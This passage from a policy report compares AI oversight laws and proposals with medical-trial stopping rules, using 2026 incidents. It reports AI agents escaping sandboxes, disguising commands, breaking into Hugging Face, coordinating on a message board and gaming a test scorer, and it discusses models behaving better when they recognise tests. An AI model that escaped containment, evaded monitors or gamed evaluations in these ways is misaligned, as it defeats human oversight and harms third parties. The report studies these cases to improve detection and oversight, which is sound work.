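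An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act could apply once a model escaped from the test and affected the EU market. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face would count because the company has European customers. The argument has some appeal, since running commands on another company's servers hardly seems like a laboratory test. But the law would then apply only after containment had failed, so a company with a badly built sandbox would face no consequences before that.

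People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a different theory, which would be more useful for continuing oversight. According to Stanciuc, they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. It is much less clear that the duty applies to a model the company never intends to sell.

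The answer may therefore differ by model. The exclusion fits the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, much would depend on whether OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market in July. The companies could also argue that the break-in ended about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties themselves had already applied for nearly a year.

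If the Commission loses this argument, it will still oversee released models, but legislators would have to change the Act to cover dangerous research. If it wins on risk assessment, developers will have a legal reason to look for risks during training, which they have mostly done voluntarily so far.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The law does not prevent the company from weakening its commitments, but if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

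SB 53 covers internal deployment more thoroughly than most rules do. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The state can thus learn about a model that the public has never seen. But the developer writes the summaries, so officials cannot easily tell whether one omits an awkward test result. Ethics boards had the same difficulty with investigators' yearly reports.

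Developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers only a loss of control or theft of model weights that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and some cases of deception by a model. Deception counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it did not happen in a test designed to produce such deception.

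The Hugging Face break-in might not meet this definition, so California might not require a developer to report even a break-in on that scale. Nobody was reported hurt. The agents did disguise some of their commands, and ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI's staff. But lawyers could still dispute whether the disguises were meant to defeat OpenAI's own controls and whether they showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

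Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The main difference from SB 53 is faster reporting: developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and may be better suited to the work than an emergency agency.

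The 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it also depends on the company's own conclusion that an incident has occurred. If a company judged a warning the way OpenAI's staff judged the alert of 27 June, it would not reach that conclusion, and the 72 hours would not start.

Neither state places anyone inside a developer to watch a training run, and neither law lets an official halt one. Both laws rely on penalties, which reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. A company may have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a run, so the publicity from a lawsuit might worry it more than the fine. California's SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation when they report certain serious dangers.

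### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the third law in this group. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation published on 2 June, lists it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a model for Congress but does not say when it takes effect. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, reports that three states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks by August, and Illinois is presumably the third.

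Of the three laws, only the Illinois one requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. OpenAI, which bases its federal proposal on the three laws, describes an audit of this kind. The auditor checks whether a large developer complies with its safety requirements, including whether it has put its framework into practice and how its internal controls and governance work. The Illinois audit probably covers much the same things.

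Such a yearly audit could find faults that persist, such as OpenAI's failure to run its monitors on the ExploitGym tests. An auditor could have found that gap at any time while it lasted by comparing a list of tests with a list of monitored tests. The auditor would be much less likely to catch a single bad decision, such as the one on 27 June, unless the visit came soon afterwards or the company had kept a good record of it. An ethics board's yearly review has the same weakness.

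A company could also pass the audit with a poor framework. ARI distinguishes between whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, and a compliance audit checks only the first. If a company replaces a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, the auditor would check only whether it considered pausing. Under ARI's proposal, the government would always judge the quality of the framework itself, using minimum standards that could not be lowered from one review to the next.

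An auditor in this system reports findings but has no authority to stop the work. A medical monitoring board also lacks that authority, but it sees results while patients are still taking the drug. An annual audit will often describe a model that the company has already replaced.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

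The accord describes four layers of control. The first applies "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and in this respect the accord is broader than the EU's powers over finished models. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment throughout, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

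The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What the companies will do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
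| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Complete an assessment | No date |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The order of these dates creates a small problem. The auditor could arrive up to a month before the company must have minimum standards, so there may be little to audit against at first. The board committee could then meet on the day the standards are due, before anyone has tested whether the company meets them. That would be acceptable for a first meeting if others followed soon, but the commitments announced in December include no schedule for later meetings. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports that, in the White House's wording, the companies only "aim" to hold the January meeting.

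The lack of a deadline for the auditors' findings matters more. A company could hire a firm on 31 December and receive the first findings a year later, after training and releasing another model, and still have kept its promise. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so the outside teams now working at OpenAI might qualify, and Apollo's placement there at least has an end date.

The accord does not give the auditor or the committee an explicit power to halt a model. Both the internal team and the committee are supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems, and a determined committee might read that as permission to demand a stop. OpenAI already has a committee that can delay releases, and it had one during the summer. The accord mainly improves on that arrangement by having the committee hear directly from an auditor as well as from managers. This might have helped at OpenAI,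 where the leaders who handled the 5 July outage had not heard about the message board.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success. Amodei's assessment seems closer to the text, which doesn't define a breach or a penalty. A company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of an administration that had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. That threat is real, but it depends on what officials want at the time.

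The task force is also building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Its leaders told the companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They had just dealt with their first case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The White House account of that meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

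An early-warning system could shorten the second of the five steps, in which a warning sign reaches an overseer, if companies had to report suspicious behaviour before deciding what it means. A rule limited to confirmed breaches would have the same weakness as the EU and state deadlines. The difficulty is the volume of reports, because AI companies run vast numbers of tests. Ethics boards had the same problem with adverse-event reports. The system would need to distinguish an agent that scans the company's internal network from one that tries a forbidden command and fails.

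### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies first wanted a body under federal supervision. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

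The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could be valuable because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and does not define who is qualified. But the companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December, perhaps before the authority exists. The authority may then have to decide whether to certify auditors that its founding companies are already paying.

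The companies are modeling their planned AI authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA works because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. The AI authority would start without that supervision, and nobody has announced what it could do to a member that broke its standards. There is no public sign that developers would have to join.

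The body's governance will matter as much as its formal powers. A working group from the companies has considered several well-known people for chief executive, but the companies have not announced who would appoint the board or whether outsiders would hold a majority. If the three founders can replace the leadership, its leaders may hesitate to issue an adverse finding against one of them. The companies could reduce this problem with long fixed terms and funding that no member can withdraw, much as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their independent supervisor.

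The reported plan focuses on tests before release, so the authority would do little about a dangerous research model unless its founders widened its task. Members could still give it real power by contract, as New York's banks did with their clearing house, and let its inspectors halt a test. They would have to accept being stopped by a body their rivals helped set up, which may be one reason they originally preferred federal oversight.

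### Proposals for federal law

Several American proposals, including one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would replace this mixture of state laws and promises with a single federal system. OpenAI's proposal and ARI's differ most clearly over whether the government should be able to stop a developer.

OpenAI proposes that the most capable models be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI did not finish the evaluation by a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

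There is a reasonable case for this. CAISI is small and fairly new, and a slow evaluator with a veto could delay useful products for reasons unrelated to safety. The arrangement also separates advice from decisions, as drug trials do, and would improve on them by making the advice public. But the deadline gives a developer little reason to help an understaffed evaluator finish. OpenAI also writes in the same document that private companies acting alone should not determine the safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with leaving every release decision to the developer.

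Under OpenAI's blueprint, certified outside assessors would periodically examine internal deployments, security and monitoring between releases, though the blueprint does not fix how often. Companies would also have to report incidents "involving deployed models". Unless that phrase includes internal use, it would exclude the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks, so a narrow federal definition could replace a broader state one. OpenAI published the blueprint about a week after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet, and before anyone there understood what this meant.

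ARI proposes much more intrusive oversight. A standing team of government examiners, modelled on the one the Federal Reserve uses for the biggest banks, would continuously check each large developer. The rules would cover companies that train models with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training, and would apply to both internal and public deployment. An incident report or a whistleblower could trigger an additional investigation. Private evaluators might later take over part of the work, but the government would keep doing some examinations itself to maintain its expertise.

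Senior officials could also order an emergency halt to development, internal deployment or release. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would have the developer pause further development or deployment until they settled the matter.

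ARI's proposal would let a government official halt work during training, which OpenAI's would not. Even so, the official might not have been able to use that power in time to protect Hugging Face. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had evidence of agents moving through an internal network, but nobody had yet been harmed, and a judge might not have thought severe harm was imminent. The evidence became much stronger on 13 July, after the break-in. ARI's rule for disputed safeguards could have been more useful than the emergency power, because an examiner who doubted the sandbox would not have had to prove that severe harm was imminent. But the rule could be abused, since almost any safeguard can be disputed, so the regulator would need to define how serious a doubt must be.

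*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that oversight start earlier, with a duty to notify the government before a large training run. This could develop into a requirement for a safety case and eventually for official approval, as with rocket launches. Independent evaluators would test the model throughout training, and the government would halt runs that did not meet its requirements. It could also deny advanced chips to a company that refused to take part. The government could detect a secret run from its use of chips and electricity alone, but it would need the evaluators' tests to notice that an approved run had begun to produce agents that break out of their sandboxes.

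## What carries over from medical trials to AI development

The table breaks nine cases from medicine and AI into the five steps from warning to halt and gives the detection lag for each case. It leaves out the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Anthropic's November delay because neither has a publicly dated warning to measure the lag from.

| Case | 1. Sign | 2. Reached an overseer | 3. Recognised | 4. Decision to stop | 5. Obeyed | Detection lag |
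|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia gene therapy | 25 June 1998: severe liver reaction | FDA, partly late; ethics boards misinformed | Not as a reason to stop | After Gelsinger's death, 17 September 1999 | Yes | Up to 449 days |
| Rennes drug trial | 10 January 2016, evening: volunteer in hospital | Yes, that evening | Next afternoon, after another dose | Same afternoon | Yes | Under 24 hours |
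| CAST | 16 September 1988: 3 events against 19 | Yes, but incomplete and coded | February to April 1989 | April 1989 | Yes | 150 to 213 days |
| CAST-II | April 1991: 12 deaths against 3 | Yes | July 1991 | July 1991 | Yes | About 3 months |
| VIGOR | November 1999: 79 events against 41 | Yes | Disputed for years | Trial ran to its end; Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 | Yes | Up to 4 years 10 months |
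| Merck's protocol 078 | April 2001: 34 deaths against 12 in two trials | Ethics boards not told; FDA got a milder count | Not during the trial | None | – | About 2 years or more |
| OpenAI's agents | About 26 May 2026: forbidden internet access | Some staff, but not the leaders responding on 5 July | 20 July | From 19 July; staff had advised against stopping on 27 June | Last copy shut down on 29 July | 55 days |
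| Anthropic's test runs | January and April 2026: break-ins | No one read the records | July and August | 23 July | Yes | About 7 and 3 months |
| OpenAI's September escape | 20 September 2026 | Not public | By 26 September | By 26 September | Kill switch failed; training paused | At most 6 days |

The most common problem was missed or late recognition. In seven of the nine cases, someone had the evidence but did not treat it as a reason to stop. The other two cases are Anthropic's test runs, whose records nobody had read, and OpenAI's September escape, where little is public about who knew what.

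Waiting was not always a mistake. CAST's board would probably have been wrong to stop in September 1988, on a count that turned out to be incomplete. But people often had no agreed standard to apply. The Rennes protocol had no rule for a single volunteer going into hospital, and VIGOR had a stopping boundary for ulcers but none for heart problems. OpenAI has not described any rule for its on-call staff to follow on 27 June. Philadelphia was the clearest exception because its protocol had a strict rule and the team ignored it.

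Missing reports were the next most common problem. The ethics boards in Philadelphia and in protocol 078 never received the figures that mattered, and the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage hadn't heard what their colleagues saw in May. Better access to information can fix this problem, but it helps much less when someone has the evidence and doesn't know how to interpret it.

Some of the lags would be longer if measured from the earliest record. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that tried and failed to break out through the package service on 8 May, 73 days before the company connected its agents with Hugging Face. The danger of drugs like those in CAST had also shown up before that trial. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a drug from the same family that had nine deaths on the drug and one on placebo but went unpublished.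 By the approximation used for CAST, that is a difference of 2.5 standard errors. It would not have been enough to condemn the drugs, but it might have made CAST's board less confident about which group was taking them.

### Why famous cases mislead

Cases become famous mostly when oversight fails. Suppose serious warnings arise in 1,000 trials and overseers act in time in 950 of them. The other 50 will produce the inquiries and lawsuits, so a list of well-known cases would consist almost entirely of failures. The table can therefore show how oversight fails, but not how often. It also makes the first step look more reliable than it is, because it could not include a danger that never produced a visible sign.

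A French trial of treatments for septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may be more typical. In July 2014 its monitoring board asked for a careful examination of serious adverse events, and the sponsor, Paris's public hospital system, suspended the trial. The suspension is little known outside the field. The trial later resumed and recruited its last patient in June 2015, according to *Design and conduct of the activated protein C and corticosteroids for human septic shock (APROCCHSS) trial*.

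The AI cases are selected in another way, because the public knows mainly about incidents that companies chose to disclose. Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN panel began with the OpenAI incident rather than another. Anthropic found its four incidents because it searched its records. A company that has never searched may have nothing to report and would therefore look safer than Anthropic.

### Where the analogy is weak

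CAST's board had a placebo group for comparison. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that VIGOR's heart results were inconclusive because the trial lacked one. A training run is usually in a worse position than VIGOR because it produces one model, with no untreated version to compare it with. If the model tries to leave its sandbox in 1 percent of tasks, the developer can compare that with the rate for last year's model, but the two models differ in many ways, and last year's rate was not necessarily safe.

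Harms are also harder to count in AI development. Doctors may disagree about what caused a death, but they will agree that the patient died. With an AI agent, staff have to decide whether a violation begins with looking through an unfamiliar folder, scanning the network, or breaking into something. A company can lower its count without changing the model by classing more incidents as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record who made each such classification, which would at least let an outsider find the doubtful ones.

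AI models sometimes adapt their behaviour to the tests used to monitor them, whereas patients in a drug trial do not adjust their symptoms to stay under the monitoring board's threshold. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it is trained or tested in order to earn more reward. One example is its agents' attempts to fool the ExploitGym scorer. Medical trials have also involved people who adapt to oversight, such as the investigator in Philadelphia who sent his ethics boards reassuring reports. But a large trial records deaths at many hospitals, which nobody could easily disguise, while an AI developer depends much more on the behaviour of the model it is testing.

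A death in a trial is as irreversible as anything an AI model might do, but enrolment limits how many people a trial can harm. The cohort at Rennes had eight members. No such limit applies if someone steals a model's weights, or if a model copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control, because nobody can recall it. Monitoring boards normally wait for harms to accumulate, and CAST's board acted after 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. Waiting suits violations that are frequent and fairly minor, but for the worst events the sensible threshold is a single case. European guidance now recommends that threshold for serious reactions in first trials on people.

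Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, argues that the incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity are a starting point, but may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. That seems right, and adaptation is the most serious of these problems because more data does not solve it.

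### What AI developers can do that doctors cannot

A developer with complete logs can use them to answer new questions about past events, whereas doctors can't test a patient's blood for a day when nobody took a sample. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their logs this way after the incidents of 2026. The logs could have provided an early warning if anyone had asked the same questions at the time.

One company's logs may still not be enough. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Local ethics boards had the same problem in the 1990s with adverse events from large trials, and the remedy was to give someone the figures for the whole trial. Developers could similarly pool their incident records, though this would mean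 sharing them with competitors.

Developers can also run an agent on the same task many times under different conditions, whereas medical researchers cannot observe a patient over the same year both with and without a drug. *agent-risk* (2026) used logs to predict the effect of adding a stopping gate, an automatic check that can end an agent's run. The replay of 1,000 logged runs gave a predicted harm rate of 3.9 percent with the gate, and the rate in 1,000 live runs with the gate was 3.0 percent. If the two sets of runs were independent, the gap is about one standard error, so chance could explain it. A developer could therefore get a reasonable estimate of a new safeguard's effect before relying on it.

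The same researchers ran each of 400 tasks three times, once with no gate, once with a gate the agents had not been told about, and once with a gate they had been told about. This design partly makes up for the missing control group. It is better than a drug trial in one respect, because the same agent gets every treatment on the same task. It also tests directly for adaptation, since any difference between the announced and unannounced gates would suggest that agents behave differently when they know about the check.

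Developers can use saved checkpoints to find out when a problem began. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) followed a published protocol to measure how often models of several sizes gave risky responses at successive points in training. Each run continued until the rate met a target and a further checkpoint confirmed it, or until the planned training examples ran out. The experiment was tiny by industry standards. The researchers reported that they had raised the budget limit from $200 to $300 after seeing some of the results, and that they had not selected, repeated or dropped any run because of its result. Drug trials have long used public protocols this way, and a frontier developer could do the same for its checkpoint tests.

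### A stopping rule for test tasks

To recognise a problem promptly, a developer needs to choose a threshold before seeing the results. Suppose it gives a model a long series of test tasks and counts serious violations, such as attempts to leave the sandbox. It decides that a violation rate of 0.1 percent is tolerable and 1 percent is not.

After each task, the developer asks how much more likely that result would be at the intolerable rate than at the tolerable one. A violation is ten times as likely (0.01/0.001). A clean task is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The evidence starts at 1, and the developer multiplies it by the appropriate factor each time. After *v* violations and *c* clean tasks, the evidence is

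*E* = 10^*v* × (0.99/0.999)^*c*.

The developer stops the run when *E* reaches 20. At that point the results are 20 times as likely at the intolerable rate as at the tolerable one.

This rule keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, however often anyone looks. The reason is easiest to see if *E* is an amount of money. Someone starts with $1 and bets on each task that the model is bad. If the true violation rate is exactly 0.1 percent, the average result of each bet is

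0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (0.99/0.999) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1,

so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. In a fair game, no more than one gambler in 20 can turn $1 into $20, because otherwise gamblers as a group would come out ahead. If the true rate is below 0.1 percent, the game is worse than fair and false alarms are rarer still.

An ordinary statistical test has no such protection, and someone who keeps checking one is certain to get a false alarm eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. CAST's alpha-spending function dealt with this by dividing the permitted error over a trial of planned size. The betting rule doesn't need a planned size, so it suits a training run that may be extended.

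A single violation cannot trigger a stop, because it raises the evidence to 10 at most. Whether more violations trigger one depends on how many clean tasks there have been.

| Violations so far | Stop if there have been no more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 177 clean tasks |
| 3 | 432 clean tasks |
| 4 | 686 clean tasks |

If the true rate is 1 percent, the rule will stop about 54 percent of runs at the second violation, within 179 tasks. The usual formula for the average divides the logarithm of the threshold by the average growth in the logarithm of the evidence per task:

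ln 20 / [0.01 ln 10 + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999)] ≈ 213 tasks.

This estimate is slightly optimistic. The formula assumes that the evidence is exactly 20 when the test stops, but the test always stops on a violation, which multiplies the evidence by ten and usually carries it well past the threshold. The true average is about 275 tasks. The overshoot also lowers the false alarm rate to about 2.4 percent, below the guaranteed limit.

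The rule can miss some violation rates between the two. The evidence grows on average only if the violation rate is above about 0.39 percent. A model with a rate of 0.3 percent has three times the rate the developer said it would tolerate, but the rule may never stop it. A developer worried about this could set the intolerable rate below 1 percent, but it would then need more tasks to reach a decision.

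A long clean record also delays the rule's response to later violations. After 1,000 clean tasks, the evidence has fallen to about 0.0001. If training then changes the model so that it commits violations in 1 percent of tasks, the rule will need roughly 900 more tasks to stop it. This weakness matters in practice because OpenAI's agents got worse during training in this way.

A developer can start a fresh count at each checkpoint, but ten counts give ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, the developer would have to raise each threshold from 20 to 200. Three violations would then stop the run if there had been no more than 177 clean tasks since the checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues use a more flexible version that spreads the bet over every possible starting point. In their simulations, the most sensitive method combined this with a running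 estimate of the failure rate.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model completes 3,000 tasks without a serious violation. If its true violation rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of such a clean record would be about 5 percent (0.999^3,000). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 0.1 percent. With a violation rate of 0.1 percent, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would still commit about 1,000 serious violations daily.

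The incidents in Anthropic's first search were much rarer than that, at about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 tasks would find nothing 88 percent of the time. To rule out a rate that high, a developer would need about 70,000 runs without an incident, and each run would have to give the model a real opportunity to break in somewhere. Automated tests are cheap enough to run that many times, whereas a drug trial of 70,000 people would be enormous. But even 70,000 runs would be very unlikely to reveal a catastrophe that might happen once in a billion tasks.

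The calculation also assumes that the tasks are separate. On the message board that OpenAI's agents built, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. A test of 3,000 agents that can communicate may be closer to one large test than to 3,000 small ones, in which case a clean result would be weaker evidence than 3,000 separate clean results.

The rule fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would commit violations in 1 percent of real tasks but none in tests it recognises, and it recognises 95 percent of them. Its violation rate in testing will be 0.05 percent, half of what the developer tolerates. Running more tests will only measure that misleading figure more precisely. The developer would have to make its tests harder to tell from real work, or also apply the rule to real work, with monitors counting the violations.

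A flawed model can pass a poorly chosen test even without any deception. Zhou and colleagues audited an AI system that extracts facts such as housing problems and substance use from doctors' notes. It agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but the figure ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. Someone who looked only at the average would have missed the weak categories. In a separate simulation, the researchers deliberately weakened a model's answers in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the fault was could prove it with about 15 to 25 tasks, but auditors who had fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed the model.

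An auditor can declare a failure as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but the researchers prove that no valid test can meaningfully award a pass before the auditor has finished the planned number of tasks. This difference matters for any review with a deadline. Even after all the tasks are finished, a pass shows only that this auditor, using this method, did not find a fault.

### Audits, evaluators, committees and pauses

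A developer that runs 1,000 test tasks a day would detect a violation rate of 1 percent in about seven hours on average. A yearly auditor would arrive about six months later. A better statistical method would not shorten that delay much, because the delay comes from how rarely the audits happen. The auditor could do a good job of checking that the company wrote down its rule before the run, applied it to every run, counted violations honestly and stopped when it had to. This kind of audit would have found the ignored halt rule in the Philadelphia trial from the blood tests and the protocol alone.

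Embedded evaluators have the advantage of knowing where to look, as METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring showed. They can also see how staff classify violations and notice if the tests leave out the kind of task on which the model misbehaves. But the public should read a favourable report from an evaluator as Zhou and colleagues would read a pass. It is reassuring in proportion to how hard the evaluator looked and how much the company let the evaluator see.

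A more basic problem with internal committees is that their authority is often unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer with many AI risk councils a score of 5 percent for oversight. The developer's framework mentioned no board risk committee and did not make clear whether the councils advise on decisions or oversee them. A written stopping rule would help an internal committee because its members could ask for the number of violations and the threshold instead of relying on a manager's impression. They would still depend on managers for the count.

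*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes giving many more people the power to stop. In its hypothetical project under government authority, any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger an initial halt, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. This makes a short stop easy to call and a long one hard to abuse, which would suit the worrying but incomplete evidence available in June 2026. It might not have changed what happened, though. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the evidence and advised against stopping, so they lacked a reason to stop but may already have had the power. An engineer from the team that had seen the agents in May might have used that power.

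The benefit of a fixed pause depends partly on how many tests the developer completes in that time. At 1,000 tasks a day, 14 days without a violation would rule out violation rates above about 0.02 percent, and 60 days would rule out rates above 0.005 percent. Running ten times as many tests a day would rule out lower rates than extending the wait to 60 days. Neither would help if the tests were the wrong ones. A fixed pause may also end halfway through the planned tests, before an auditor can award a pass.

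It would be better to end a pause when a specified review is complete. Under the proposal for a centralised project, technical teams could not resume training until they had presented the board with a safety case, a structured argument that the risks were tolerable. The French septic shock trial followed a similar process after it first stopped, in October 2011, because the maker of one of its drugs had withdrawn the product. An ethics committee and the national medicines agency both had to approve the plan to continue, and patients could not join again for almost seven months. That is a long wait over a withdrawn drug, and a developer could reasonably object to such delays. But OpenAI restarted its tests in July after only two days, with no known outside review, and a developer could pause for much longer than that without waiting seven months.

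### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two clocks that would show whether reviewers are keeping up with development. For each new generation of model, a company would publish how long the model took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to review it. The reviewers would have to define the review before they began. It would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

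Rosenbacke and colleagues call the second figure "time to check" and distinguish it from "time to understand." Checking ends when the reviewers finish the specified work, while the work of understanding a model may never end. They also acknowledge that a long review can still be inadequate, and propose no fixed ratio between the two clocks.

Their larger concern is "review debt", their term for questions about one model that are still unresolved when the company moves on to the next. Suppose a company finishes a model every 16 weeks and has one review team, which needs 20 weeks per model. The first review ends 20 weeks after the first model is ready. The second can't start until then, so it ends 24 weeks after the second model is ready. The fifth review ends 36 weeks after the fifth model is ready, and by then the company has finished two more models.

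Hiring a second team would stop the delay from growing but would not remove it. Every review would still take 20 weeks and end four weeks after the next model was ready. If the first review found that the model had learned to hide its reasoning, the second model might have inherited that behavior before anyone could warn its developers. To prevent this, the company would have to shorten the reviews or postpone the next model.

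For this reason, the companies would also publish a rule in advance stating what reviewers must finish before the next major step. It might require them to complete certain tests, examine any serious incidents, and resolve each important uncertainty or explicitly accept it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to registering a drug trial before it starts, which makes it harder to change the standard for success afterwards. The rule addresses the main weakness of a fixed pause because the wait would last until the required work was done. Its effectiveness would depend heavily on how easily a company could "accept" an uncertainty. If one executive's signature is enough, the company could clear the debt on paper without fixing the problem in the model.

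A company could also manipulate the clocks. It might start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finished on time. Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would therefore keep both clocks, record the building time in stages and publish any change in the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, the company would keep the clocks itself and disclose that it does. The proposal presents this interim arrangement as a step one company could take alone, because it would reveal little about the company's models' abilities and would not oblige it to slow down. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping more records, but the proposal doesn't depend on any particular product.

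The building clock ends when a model is ready for release, so a company might conclude that it has nothing to publish about a model it doesn't plan to release. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in 2026. To close this gap, the clocks would also have to cover internal deployment, and perhaps every training run above a certain size.

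They would also provide little information about a problem that arises and spreads within one week of testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest also recording the interval from the first material sign of a problem to an adequate assessment of it, citing OpenAI's delay of about two months as an example. This interval is essentially the detection lag. A company could publish it for every serious incident, along with the date of the earliest sign in its logs, so that readers could distinguish the time before anyone looked from the time after someone had looked but not understood the problem. For OpenAI's agents, the first period would be the 18 days from 8 to 26 May, and the second would be the 55 days that followed.
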